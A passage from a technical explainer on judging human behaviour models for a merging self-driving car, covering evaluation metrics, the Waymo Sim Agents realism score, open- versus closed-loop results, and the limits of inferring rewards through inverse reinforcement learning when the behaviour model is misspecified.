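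The fourth measure is KL divergence for one feature at a time. The designer compares the model's distribution of each feature, such as speed or acceleration, with the human distribution, and may average the results. Each comparison is easy to interpret, but a model can match every feature separately and still combine them wrongly. For example, human drivers sometimes approach the car ahead quickly and sometimes follow it at five metres, but they seldom do both at once.

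### Splitting the data by person

If the same driver appears in both the training and test data, a model can score well by learning that driver's habits. The merging car will meet drivers who are not in the data, so all recordings of one person should be on the same side of the split. Jiang and colleagues did this for their handover experiment, in which one person passes an object to another. They fitted one set of models to six pairs of participants and another set to six other pairs. For highway driving, they split the data by recording, with 40 recordings in one part and 20 in the other.

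The number of people also limits how certain the score can be. Twenty drivers with 1,000 moments each give 20,000 data points, but moments from the same driver resemble each other, so the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 20,000. Hou therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling participants rather than single choices. In some of the tasks, each participant also has equal weight, so that someone who made many choices does not dominate the average.

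Splitting the data by person tests the model on new people, but only in situations it has already seen. One of Hou's models had trained on data from other participants in some of the experiments used to test it, and Hou treats its scores on those experiments as performance in familiar situations. The designer who splits her data by driver learns how well the model predicts a new driver on the roads and in the traffic she recorded.

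### Rare behaviour

Most recorded driving is uneventful. Suppose that someone cuts in front of the recorded driver in 1% of the moments, and compare two models:

| | NLL in ordinary moments (99%) | Probability given to the driver's real reaction when cut off (1%) | Overall NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 10% | 0.221 |
| Model B | 0.22 | 60% | 0.223 |

Model A has the better average score, but it assigns only a 10% probability to what drivers actually do when a car cuts in. The merging car's planner will use the model to predict behaviour in that very situation. The designer can detect this weakness by scoring cut-ins separately, if she has enough recorded examples.

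Recorded data often contain too few examples of a behaviour to fit a model of it reliably. Jiang and colleagues used highD, a German data set of highway recordings with about 110,000 vehicle trajectories but only around 14,000 lane changes, of which just 5,600 were completed within the filmed stretch of road. They judged this too little to fit a lane-changing rule reliably, so they fitted only the car-following behaviour of their rule-based drivers to highD and took standard lane-changing values from earlier work.

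### The realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The robotaxi company Waymo has run a public contest for models of road users since 2023. Each entry receives one second of recorded movement and a map, and must produce 32 possible futures for everyone in the scene. According to *ECoSim* (2026), each future lasts eight seconds and includes up to 128 road users. Waymo explains in *Sim Agents* that it needs such models because road users played back from a recording can't respond when the robot car changes its behaviour.

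The score combines several of the ideas above. For each road user, the evaluator collects the simulated values of a feature such as speed, sorts them into bins, and looks up the share of simulated values in the bin where the real value fell. It does this for every moment, takes the geometric mean of the shares, and adds up the features with fixed weights:

realism = Σ w_d · (geometric mean of the probabilities of the real values of feature d)

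If the real speed falls half the time in a bin with probability 0.6 and half the time in a bin with probability 0.3, the speed score is √(0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.42. The original version has nine features in three groups: how each road user moves, how close it comes to others, and where it is on the road. Collisions count more heavily because they are safety-critical failures, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

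Even a perfect simulator would score below 1. If a driver's speed is equally likely to fall into any of four bins, a model that matches those odds gives the right bin a probability of only 0.25. This is probably part of why leading models score much lower on motion than on staying on the road. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that *SMART-R1*, a leading model on the 2025 leaderboard, scores 0.49 for motion, 0.81 for interaction, 0.92 for the map-based features and 0.7855 overall.

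The bins pool all moments of a simulated drive. A simulated driver who brakes two seconds too late after being cut off can therefore get the same speed score as one who brakes on time, although the distance and collision features may reveal the difference. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) explain in *RLFTSim* that the score ignores timing deliberately, so that it doesn't strictly test whether a simulated driver imitates one recorded drive step by step when a real driver could have done several reasonable things.

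Ahmadi and colleagues also use the score as a training reward. The score applies to a group of 32 futures, so they calculate each future's contribution by removing it and recomputing the score. Their model's realism improved. But when developers train directly on a score, a higher value is weaker evidence that the model has improved in ways the score doesn't measure.

Waymo revised the metrics in 2025, adding one for running red lights and a new filter for time to collision, so newer and older leaderboards aren't directly comparable. Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but on its *Challenges* page it invites researchers to keep submitting to the leaderboards.

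The value of a high score depends on how the model will be used. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse calls a driving policy human-like if it blends in statistically with human drivers, and assumes that such policies are more likely to work on real roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, was trained on 52 days of human driving. It collided more and completed fewer tasks than policies that scored 0.68 to 0.725 and had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves.

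The merging car poses a further difficulty because the simulated road users react to one another, but the evaluator compares them with the single future that was recorded. If Waymo's car waited behind a driver in the recording, the score contains no information about what the driver would have done if the car had merged in front.

### Error on recordings and error while driving

In 2023, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* tested how much this matters by letting a simulated car drive with different predictors. The researchers trained ten predictors on data from a traffic simulator, but two were too slow to drive with. The other eight ranged from one that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity to neural networks that take the map and other road users into account. The car drove 50 scenarios with each of the eight, among simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

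The car used one of two planners. The simpler one looks a short time ahead, avoids collisions based on the predicted paths and ignores uncertainty. The other, DESPOT, searches through possible futures and allows for other road users' responses. Both planners controlled only the car's speed along a fixed 50-metre path. The researchers graded each drive on how often the car came within a metre of someone, how fast it went and how smoothly it drove.

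Average displacement error on recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance under either planner. With the DESPOT planner, driving tended to be better when the predictor had larger errors, but the researchers dismiss this trend as implausible and statistically unsupported. Best-of-K error correlated somewhat better with driving performance, but not reliably.

The researchers then measured the same displacement error during the drives, where each predictor faced traffic that its own car had influenced. This error tracked driving performance much more closely than the recorded error did. For the simple planner, they attribute 77.0% of the mismatch between recorded error and driving performance to other road users' responses. For DESPOT, they attribute 70.3%.

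These percentages are changes in correlation. A perfect error measure would have a correlation of −1 with driving performance. The total mismatch from this value was 1.00 for the simple planner and 1.65 for DESPOT, which implies that recorded error had correlations of about 0 and +0.65. Measuring the error while driving lowered these by 0.77 and 1.16, to about −0.77 and −0.51. With only eight predictors, a correlation of −0.51 could easily arise by chance.

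The percentages also can't be read as shares of a total. For the simple planner, scoring the best of several forecasts instead of a single one changed the correlation by 0.70, and 0.77 and 0.70 alone add up to more than 1.00. The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of cause and effect. A car that drives smoothly may disturb its neighbours less, making them easier to predict.

The finding still fits the merge well. Other drivers pass the car if its predictor makes it hesitate and brake if its predictor makes it push in, so one set of recordings can't contain both kinds of traffic. But the strength of this effect depended on how the simulated road users responded, and real ones may respond more or less.

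### Prediction speed

The sophisticated planner calls its predictor many times before it acts, so a slow predictor leaves it less time to search. To measure this effect, the researchers ran the simulator in real time and then thirty times slower, which gave every predictor more time to compute.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Driving score in real time | Driving score, simulator slowed 30 times |
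|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (a network that uses the map) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest recorded trajectories | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, the two simplest predictors drove best by a wide margin. With more computing time, the LSTM overtook constant velocity, and HiVT nearly caught up. The real-time results would differ on faster hardware, and these predictors are several years old. But a recorded test that allows unlimited computing time can't show how slow prediction affects driving. The designer should time her model on the car's computer, at the prediction rate her planner requests.

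Driving performance was only weakly linked to whether successive forecasts agreed with one another and to how much the errors varied, two other properties that might have explained the results.

### Human models as training partners

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues asked whether any of the usual scores would have picked the best human model for training a robot. Their robots learned by practising against a human model instead of planning with it. The researchers built eight models of highway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object.

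Three of the driving models are rules for following the car ahead (Gipps, Krauß and the Intelligent Driver Model), each combined with the same lane-changing rule. Three are neural networks fitted to highD: one that outputs a single action, one that outputs several possible actions with probabilities, and one that attends to the surrounding cars. The last two sample their accelerations randomly. The handover models include two rules for hand movement and one model that recombines recorded movements, none of which responds to the receiver. They also include three neural networks that respond to the receiver's hand.

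The researchers used each model to train a robot policy three times, from different random starting points. They then averaged the policies' rewards across all of that task's test models, which they had fitted to separate data. They used this average, R, as a measure of how useful the training model was.

The scores make up the other side of the comparison. Fréchet distance, density and coverage require numerical representations of trajectories. The researchers produced one set with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which human trajectories vary most, and another with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress trajectories and restore them. They also computed KL divergence for four driving features and six handover features, and two measures of whether the generated trajectories vary as much as human ones.

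For each score, they took the model it ranks highest and computed

regret = (R_best − R_picked) / (R_best − R_worst)

A regret of 0 means the score selected the most useful training model, and 1 means it selected the least useful. Unlike the hindsight regret that Nakamura and colleagues computed for single drives, this regret compares models over a whole test.

| Score used to pick the model | Regret on the highway | Regret in the handover |
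|---|---|---|
| Average feature KL | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| KL of acceleration | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| KL of speed | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, principal components | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, autoencoder | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Coverage, principal components | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Coverage, autoencoder | 0.00 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

No score did well in both tasks under all settings. Density was the most reliable score in the handover, where its regret never exceeded 0.07, but it led to poor choices in most of the highway tests that used the autoencoder. The ranges in the table come from technical choices unrelated to human behaviour. When the autoencoder compressed highway trajectories to 16 numbers, widening its hidden layer from 64 units to 256 raised the regret of Fréchet distance from 0.00 to 0.61.

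KL divergence on single features sometimes worked, but the useful features differed between the tasks. Acceleration was an excellent guide on the highway and the worst possible one in the handover, where the curvature of the hand's path did best. A designer could only have learned which feature to use by training and testing the robots, which would have made the score unnecessary.

In the handover experiment, the model that recombines recorded movements had the lowest average KL divergence, and its trajectories looked among the most human to the researchers. Choosing a model by Fréchet distance also selected it every time. Yet it was the least useful training partner, possibly in part because it doesn't respond to the receiver's hand, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

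### A low divergence and a 63% crash rate

On the highway, the model with the best average feature KL was also the best training partner, but the crash rates make this metric hard to accept as a measure of human-likeness.

| Driving model | Average feature KL | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, single action | 0.03 | 63% |
| Random accelerations | 0.05 | 91% |
| Random accelerations, wider sideways range | 0.06 | 98% |
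| Neural network, several possible actions | 0.10 | 49% |
| Neural network with attention | 0.15 | 45% |
| Gipps rule | 0.23 | 0% |
| Krauß rule | 0.29 | 0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.31 | 0.06% |

The model closest to real drivers by this measure crashed in 63% of its simulated drives and left the road in 75%. Cars that accelerate at random ranked second and third, and the three rules that almost never lead to a crash ranked last.

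Much of this is explained by the four features measured, which are speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and speed relative to that car. They don't include crashes or position in the lane. The rules probably score worse because they produce driving that is too regular, and KL divergence heavily penalises a model for leaving out things that people sometimes do, whereas random acceleration leaves out very little.

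A designer could easily catch this by counting crashes, as Jiang and colleagues did. A failure that nobody has thought to count is harder to catch. If a model's drivers look right on every listed feature but never make room for a merging car, its average score will be as good as if they did.

### How much the training result proves

Choosing a model at random would have done fairly well in some of these tests. In the handover, at least three of the six models have a regret of 0.07 or less, so a random choice would give a near-perfect result at least half the time. Jiang and colleagues call a score useful if its regret is below the average regret of all the scores, which they treat as the result of choosing at random. But the scores' average regret differs from that of a randomly chosen model, and if every score were misleading, half of them might still look useful by this standard. The evidence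 that the scores are inconsistent is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular one works.

Like this experiment, the one from 2023 relied only on simulated people to judge the results. A training partner also serves a different purpose from a model inside a planner. Practising among cars that crash may teach a robot to keep its distance. But if the merging car's planner used the same network to predict the driver behind, it would plan around very unlikely crashes and might never find a gap it rates as safe. Jiang and colleagues did not test their models inside a planner, so their ranking doesn't show which one the designer should use in hers.

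### Accuracy and variety

In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) fed a planner the output of three neural predictors, each of which supplied six possible paths per road user, in 9,059 driving scenes from the nuScenes data set. They then correlated several scores with how safely, smoothly and efficiently the car drove.

Lower displacement error went with slightly worse driving, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40 for the three predictors. Best-of-K error gave nearly the same figures. The researchers argue that accuracy matters in simple scenes, such as steady highway traffic, while in critical scenes such as busy crossings the planner needs to know the full variety of what others may do. They built a combined score,

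score = P · variety − (1 − P) · ADE

where P is the probability, estimated by a separate network, that the scene is critical, and variety measures how widely the predicted paths spread. Its correlations with driving performance were 0.22, 0.27 and 0.18. These are positive, but weak. Variety alone was erratic, with a correlation of 0.61 for one predictor and −0.59 for the other two.

The correlations show that a designer can't use displacement error to tell which scenes her car will handle badly, but they don't show that choosing the less accurate of two predictors will improve the car. They compare different scenes with the same predictor in the car. On fast roads, forecasts miss by more metres and the car also covers ground more quickly, which would make larger errors correlate with better driving.

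### Recorded scores that measure more than distance

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) uses published results from two benchmarks to compare whole driving systems' scores on recorded traffic with their results in a simulator. NAVSIM judges a single four-second plan against recorded traffic. In Bench2Drive, the system drives 220 short routes among simulated road users who react. The scores are for planners rather than human models, but they show how much the choice of score can matter.

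Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, which is not statistically significant. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score. NAVSIM's own score had a much stronger rank correlation, 0.90 across eight systems. It is the product of a term for not causing collisions, a term for staying on the road, and a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision.

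With only eight pairs of results, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Repeated runs of one system in the simulator can differ by around 5 points out of 100. The systems also differ in their sensors and training data.

SafeDrive was one of the exceptions. On NAVSIM it ranked third overall and had the best scores of all eight for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it ranked fifth in the simulator, where a car loses points for driving too slowly. The researchers suggest that caution which barely lowers the score over four seconds can lower it more over a whole route, for example when the car misses a green light. They also point out that a car which cuts in narrowly can look safe on NAVSIM because the other car continues on its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve.

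Replayed traffic can also mislead a car in the opposite direction. Yadav and Meisen warn that a car trained with it may learn to wait for a gap that is certain to open in the recording, and so never learn to negotiate for space. A merging car with this habit could appear to have good judgement in every test that uses recorded traffic.

### When recorded scores help

Scores on recorded behaviour are most dependable for comparing versions of one model. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which error on recordings and failures while driving fell together along a smooth curve as researchers gave one type of model more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different types of model. The designer therefore has reason to expect the car to drive better if she doubles her training data and the held-out NLL drops. She has much less reason to expect this if a neural network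 beats a reward-based model by the same amount.

Tests on recorded behaviour are also good for rejecting models. A model that predicts held-out drivers worse than uniform guessing, or gives zero probability to things drivers do, has a defect that no planner will fix. The test needs few resources and applies to every model in the same way. Yadav and Meisen train their car among simulated drivers who react to it, but test it in replayed traffic because otherwise they couldn't separate the car's ability from the quality of the simulated drivers.

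A model's score on recorded behaviour is more informative when the robot has little influence on the person, or when people in the recordings faced the same manoeuvre the robot is considering. A car crossing the junction 100 metres ahead will do the same thing whichever lane the robot chooses, so its recorded behaviour is a fair test. For the driver approaching in the left lane, the designer needs recordings of people merging in front of other people at similar gaps and speeds. She can then check whether the model's predicted chance of yielding matches how often drivers in each group yielded in those recordings, and use the result directly in the comparison with 10/11.

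## Inferring a reward when the behaviour model is wrong

A model can predict recorded behaviour well and still contain the wrong reward. This matters most if the robot is meant to serve the person it models, or has to predict what people will do in situations the recordings don't cover.

### What a yielding driver leaves open

Suppose a driver yields 95% of the time. In the Boltzmann model with two actions, the odds of yielding are exp(βd), where d is how much more yielding is worth to the driver than refusing. Therefore

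βd = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

More recordings of the same choice make this product more precise, but they can't split it into β and d.

| β | d | The driver this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | Slightly prefers to yield, and rarely errs |
| 1 | 2.94 | Prefers to yield, and sometimes errs |
| 0.1 | 29.4 | Strongly prefers to yield, but acts almost at random on smaller matters |
| −1 | −2.94 | Prefers to refuse, and usually picks the action he likes less |

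The last driver fits the recordings as well as the others do, although he sounds absurd. Designers exclude him by assuming β is positive.

If β is positive and the same everywhere, getting its value wrong does little damage. Skalse and Abate prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the Boltzmann model still recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the reward. But the scale matters when a robot weighs one person's wishes against another's. If two workers share a factory robot and it overestimates β for one of them, it will underestimate how much that worker cares.

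A β that changes with the situation is more of a problem. Suppose a driver values yielding 1 unit more than refusing in both light and heavy traffic, but concentrates harder in heavy traffic, so his β rises from 1 to 3. He yields 73% of the time in light traffic and 95% in heavy traffic. A designer who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer that he values yielding about 3 units more than refusing in heavy traffic. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong overall β is the only error in the behaviour model that is guaranteed to preserve the full ranking.

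The Boltzmann model can be wrong in more ways if the designer only needs to know which policies are best for the person. It still identifies those policies correctly as long as the person's most probable action in every situation is the best one. The driver who concentrates harder in heavy traffic meets this condition, but a driver who usually fails to brake for motorcycles because he doesn't see them may not. A model that assumes people always act optimally has no such tolerance for error.

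### Why simplicity doesn't separate wishes from mistakes

The designer could try to learn the driver's reward and his mistakes together, and choose the simplest account that fits. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that simplicity alone can't settle the matter. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour.
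2. The simplest account is the reward and planner that together need the shortest computer program to describe them.
3. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. So a pair that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
4. Some absurd pairs come within a few lines of code of that minimum. One combines a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the driver does and 0 for anything else. Another combines a planner that always picks the worst action with a penalty for whatever the driver does. A third has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it and reproduces the driver's habits.

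These pairs all fit the driver's behaviour perfectly but give completely different accounts of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann think the true pair probably takes longer to describe than the absurd ones, since it includes extra information, such as how the driver would act if he wanted something else. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the results showing that the reward and the behaviour model can't both be learned from a single stream of data.

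The true pair of reward and planner could be shorter than the absurd pairs, but only by a few lines. This would happen if the shortest program for a driver's behaviour itself consisted of his wishes and his way of planning, because the absurd pairs would then have to contain the true pair plus some extra code. The four steps don't rule this out. But a margin that small depends on the programming language, which the designer chooses, and in any language, reversing the signs of both reward and planner adds almost nothing to the length.

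In practice, people who infer rewards restrict which rewards and planners they consider. A reward written as a weighted sum of distance, progress and harsh braking can't express "1 for whatever this driver does", and a positive β rules out the planner that picks the worst action. But these restrictions are assumptions about people, and recordings of behaviour can't confirm them.

A designer can also study how people go wrong when she knows what they are trying to achieve, for example by paying volunteers for the points they score in a driving simulator. She must then assume that people make the same mistakes when they pursue their own goals. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behaviour model and the reward in two separate steps, but they met significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

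Most designers assume a behaviour model and use it to infer the reward. Since the assumption is never quite true, they need to know how much the error can change the inferred reward.

### A tiny model error with a large effect

Hong and Bhatia studied this together with Anca Dragan. In their set-up, a person with true reward parameters θ\* behaves as H, and the robot's model M gives the probability of each action for any θ. The robot picks the estimate θ̂ that makes the recorded actions most probable under M. They measure the model's error in two ways:

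worst-case divergence = the largest KL(H‖M) over all situations and all values of θ

weighted divergence = the average KL(H‖M) at θ\*, over the situations the person visits

The worst-case divergence is small only if the model is nearly right everywhere. Hong and Bhatia use it for their negative result because showing that even such a model can fail makes the result more striking. For their positive result, they use the weighted divergence, which ignores errors in situations the person never meets.

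The negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model, any set of recorded actions and any ε above zero, there is a possible human whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in that reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration.

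Their example has a single recorded action. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1, with reward

r(a; θ) = a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ)

When θ is near 0, low numbers give the highest reward, and when θ is near 1, high numbers do. The robot assumes Boltzmann behaviour, so when it sees the person choose a = 1, it infers that θ is close to 1. But if θ is below 0.001, this person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. Her true θ is close to 0, so the robot's estimate is wrong by almost the whole range of θ.

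The quirk causes only a small model error. If the interval has a width of 10⁻¹², she picks a number inside it only about three times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.006. The recorded action is her most likely one only in the sense that it has the highest probability density. A hundred of her choices would nearly always contain enough ordinary evidence to favour a θ near 0 over one near 1.

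Hong and Bhatia consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the human's biases have to occur exactly at the actions in the data. Real people's biases don't depend on which actions a designer recorded. Still, the result shows that a small divergence alone doesn't guarantee an accurate inferred reward.

### When a better model gives a better reward

To get a guarantee, Hong and Bhatia assume strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again as θ rises further. In their example, raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla.

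Sensible behaviour can violate the assumption. In one example on a three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up then supports two separate ranges of θ, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other.

Under the assumption, the expected squared error obeys

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · weighted divergence

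With unlimited data, the model's fit at the true θ\* falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the weighted divergence, so moving from θ\* to the best fit, θ̂, can improve the fit by at most that amount. Because of the curvature, if θ\* and θ̂ are a distance x apart, the fit at θ\* must be worse by at least (c/2)x². So (c/2)x² can't exceed the weighted divergence.

The guarantee depends heavily on c. For the driver who chooses between yielding and refusing, with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of yielding. It falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because someone who nearly always yields reveals little about how strongly he prefers it. If the designer limits d to between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error in d of up to 0.67. If she widens the limits to between −6 and 6, the same divergence allows an error of about 2.8. Without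 limits, c is zero and there is no guarantee.

The designer also can't measure the divergence in the formula, because a held-out test scores the model at θ̂, the best-fitting reward, while the formula uses the model's error at θ\*, the true reward. Suppose a driver has a true d of 1 and a β of 2.94. A model that assumes β = 1 infers d = 2.94 and predicts his 95% choice rate exactly, so its divergence on the recordings is zero. At the true d, it would have predicted 73%, a divergence of 0.16.

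### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

The experiments test whether ordinary human biases cause the large errors that the negative result allows. In three small grid worlds, an agent can walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. It slips in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The robot has to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimate the slipping, so they attempt the dangerous route too often. Others discount the future too heavily and prefer the waypoint.

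In all three worlds, small divergences came with small reward errors, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one world, the reward error rose much faster than in the others as the misjudgement of slipping grew, but the divergence rose faster too.

Hong and Bhatia found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines push or had not finished learning the game.

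They then recorded ten people playing. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one network to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human. They started with a model of a near-optimal player, and the inferred position became more accurate as they mixed in more of the imitation network.

This result supports the claim that better models give better rewards, but the test was easy. The experiment moved the model in a straight line towards one that was correct by construction. Designers improving a model of drivers have no known correct model to move towards, and may fix one error while leaving another that used to cancel it. The experiment also merged ten people into one average player with a single unknown number.

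### A slightly wrong discount

A behaviour model also has to assume how steeply the person discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that if this discount factor is wrong, the inferred reward can have the wrong optimal policies. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but left the question for later. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking.

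Their explanation uses a choice between a direct route and a detour, and it is easy to add numbers. Suppose a driver can go straight home in one step or take a side road in two. Consider two candidate rewards:

| | Straight home | Side road, first step | Side road, second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward B | 1 | 90 | −99 |

If the driver's discount factor is 0.90, the side road is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under A and 90 − 0.9 × 99 = 0.9 under B. He behaves the same way with either reward, so however long we watch him at this junction, we can't tell which reward he has. If the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.89, the side road is worth 0.89 under A, so the robot goes straight home. Under B it is worth 1.89, so the robot takes the side road.

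With a smaller mismatch, the same problem still arises if the rewards that cancel each other are larger. Capping the rewards doesn't help, because dividing every number in the table by 100 doesn't change any ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions make a difference, even the slightest error in the discount rules out a guarantee better than 0.5. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order.

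A wrong belief about how the world responds to actions has the same effect. On a slippery grid, for example, someone who steps right moves straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so people on the slippery grid behave the same under either. On a dry grid, where a step right always goes straight right, that step gets 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

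The 2024 results also cover small errors in the observed behaviour. If a driver yields 50.1% of the time, fitting the Boltzmann model gives a very slight preference for yielding, but at 49.9% the preference reverses, so two nearly identical drivers lead to opposite rewards. At high yielding rates, a change from 95% to 94% only lowers βd from 2.94 to 2.75. In their longer paper of the same year, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which they expect to be unlikely. But requiring a minimum reward size would not solve the problem, because a reward can contain large terms that never affect behaviour while the part that drives choices is tiny.

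When a driver chooses almost evenly between options, the recordings look the same whether he hardly cares which he gets or cares a great deal but chooses badly. A robot that serves the wrong preference does him little harm in the first case but a lot in the second.

### Why the two sets of results disagree

Hong and Bhatia also prove that the divergence caused by a wrong discount shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount, so under log-concavity the bound on the reward error shrinks too. This result and the one above are both correct, despite seeming to contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions.

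| | Bound on the average error | Worst-case results |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A family with a few parameters | Every function of situation, action and outcome |
| Rewards that fit the data | Exactly one | Usually many |
| Meaning of a small error | The parameters are close | The policies have nearly the same ranking |
| What a guarantee must cover | The true reward, averaged over data sets | Every reward the person might have |

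Most of the disagreement over discounts comes from the assumption about which rewards are possible. In the grid worlds, only the value of the goal is unknown, so no candidate reward resembles the 90 followed by −99. If such rewards had been candidates, more than one would have fitted the data, and the assumption of a unique answer would have failed.

Skalse and Abate object that this uniqueness rarely holds in practice and that Hong and Bhatia leave open whether log-concavity does. They also object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for yielding are close together but make opposite actions optimal, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but make the same action optimal. These are fair criticisms of the bound as a safety guarantee. The bound is also loose. For two actions with rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.98 and 0.99, it only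 guarantees a divergence below 200. Even a model that predicts a 99% chance of yielding for a driver who yields half the time has a divergence of only 1.6.

The worst-case results have the opposite weakness, because a single strange reward is enough to rule out a guarantee. For drivers, for example, a reward of 90 for entering a side road and −99 for leaving it seems implausible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this weakness and suggest limiting the set of rewards or asking how often the error is large instead of whether it can ever be large.

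A designer who uses half a dozen features that she has good reason to believe in is closer to the situation Hong and Bhatia describe, and can expect a better behaviour model to improve the reward she infers. If she uses a neural network that can represent almost any reward, she is closer to the worst case. But a short list of features may leave out something people care about, such as blind spots.

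### Biases that reveal what people want

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism, and an exaggerated sense of control over chance. When the robot knew the bias exactly, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the inferred reward was more accurate than it was from rational behaviour. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

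In their driving example, a simulated driver has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much speed matters. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the same two cars whichever reward she has, so her behaviour reveals nothing about it. If she plans only three or five steps ahead and cares a lot about speed, she leaves the road to overtake, which reveals that preference.

| Driver's planning horizon | Typical probability the robot gives the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true weights (1 = same direction) | Return from planning with the inferred reward |
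|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The probabilities in the table are geometric means calculated from the published scores; guessing among four rewards would give 25%. The last column, which is on a normalised scale, shows how much reward error and planning loss can differ. With the seven-step driver, the inferred weights point in a very different direction from the true ones, yet a car that plans with them still earns 0.856.

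The benefit disappears if the robot doesn't know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the robot assume Boltzmann behaviour, its inferences were often worse than its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. The robot assumes that she weighed both, so it infers that the near reward is not much smaller than the far one, even if it is much smaller.

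The robot's model of the bias often only had to be roughly right. In many cases, the robot did much better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused a steep discount with a fixed planning horizon, which are both forms of short-sightedness. A designer who suspects that drivers look only a few seconds ahead should therefore model that short-sightedness, even if she has to guess the number of seconds. The evidence all comes from simulated people with a single bias each, whereas real drivers have several.

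### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen action with the other available ones, so the robot must know what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

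The experiments used four grid worlds in which a simulated robot had the wrong list of a simulated person's options. Regret is how much more reward the robot would have earned if it had known the real list.

| Best option is on | How the robot's list differs from the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | It leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Both lists | It adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
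| Both lists | It does both | −0.001 |
| The robot's list only | It adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| The robot's list only | It does both | 2.059 |

When the best option is on both lists, the person picks it either way, so the robot's mistake does little harm on average. Adding options even helped slightly. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and the two lists are just as likely to be swapped.

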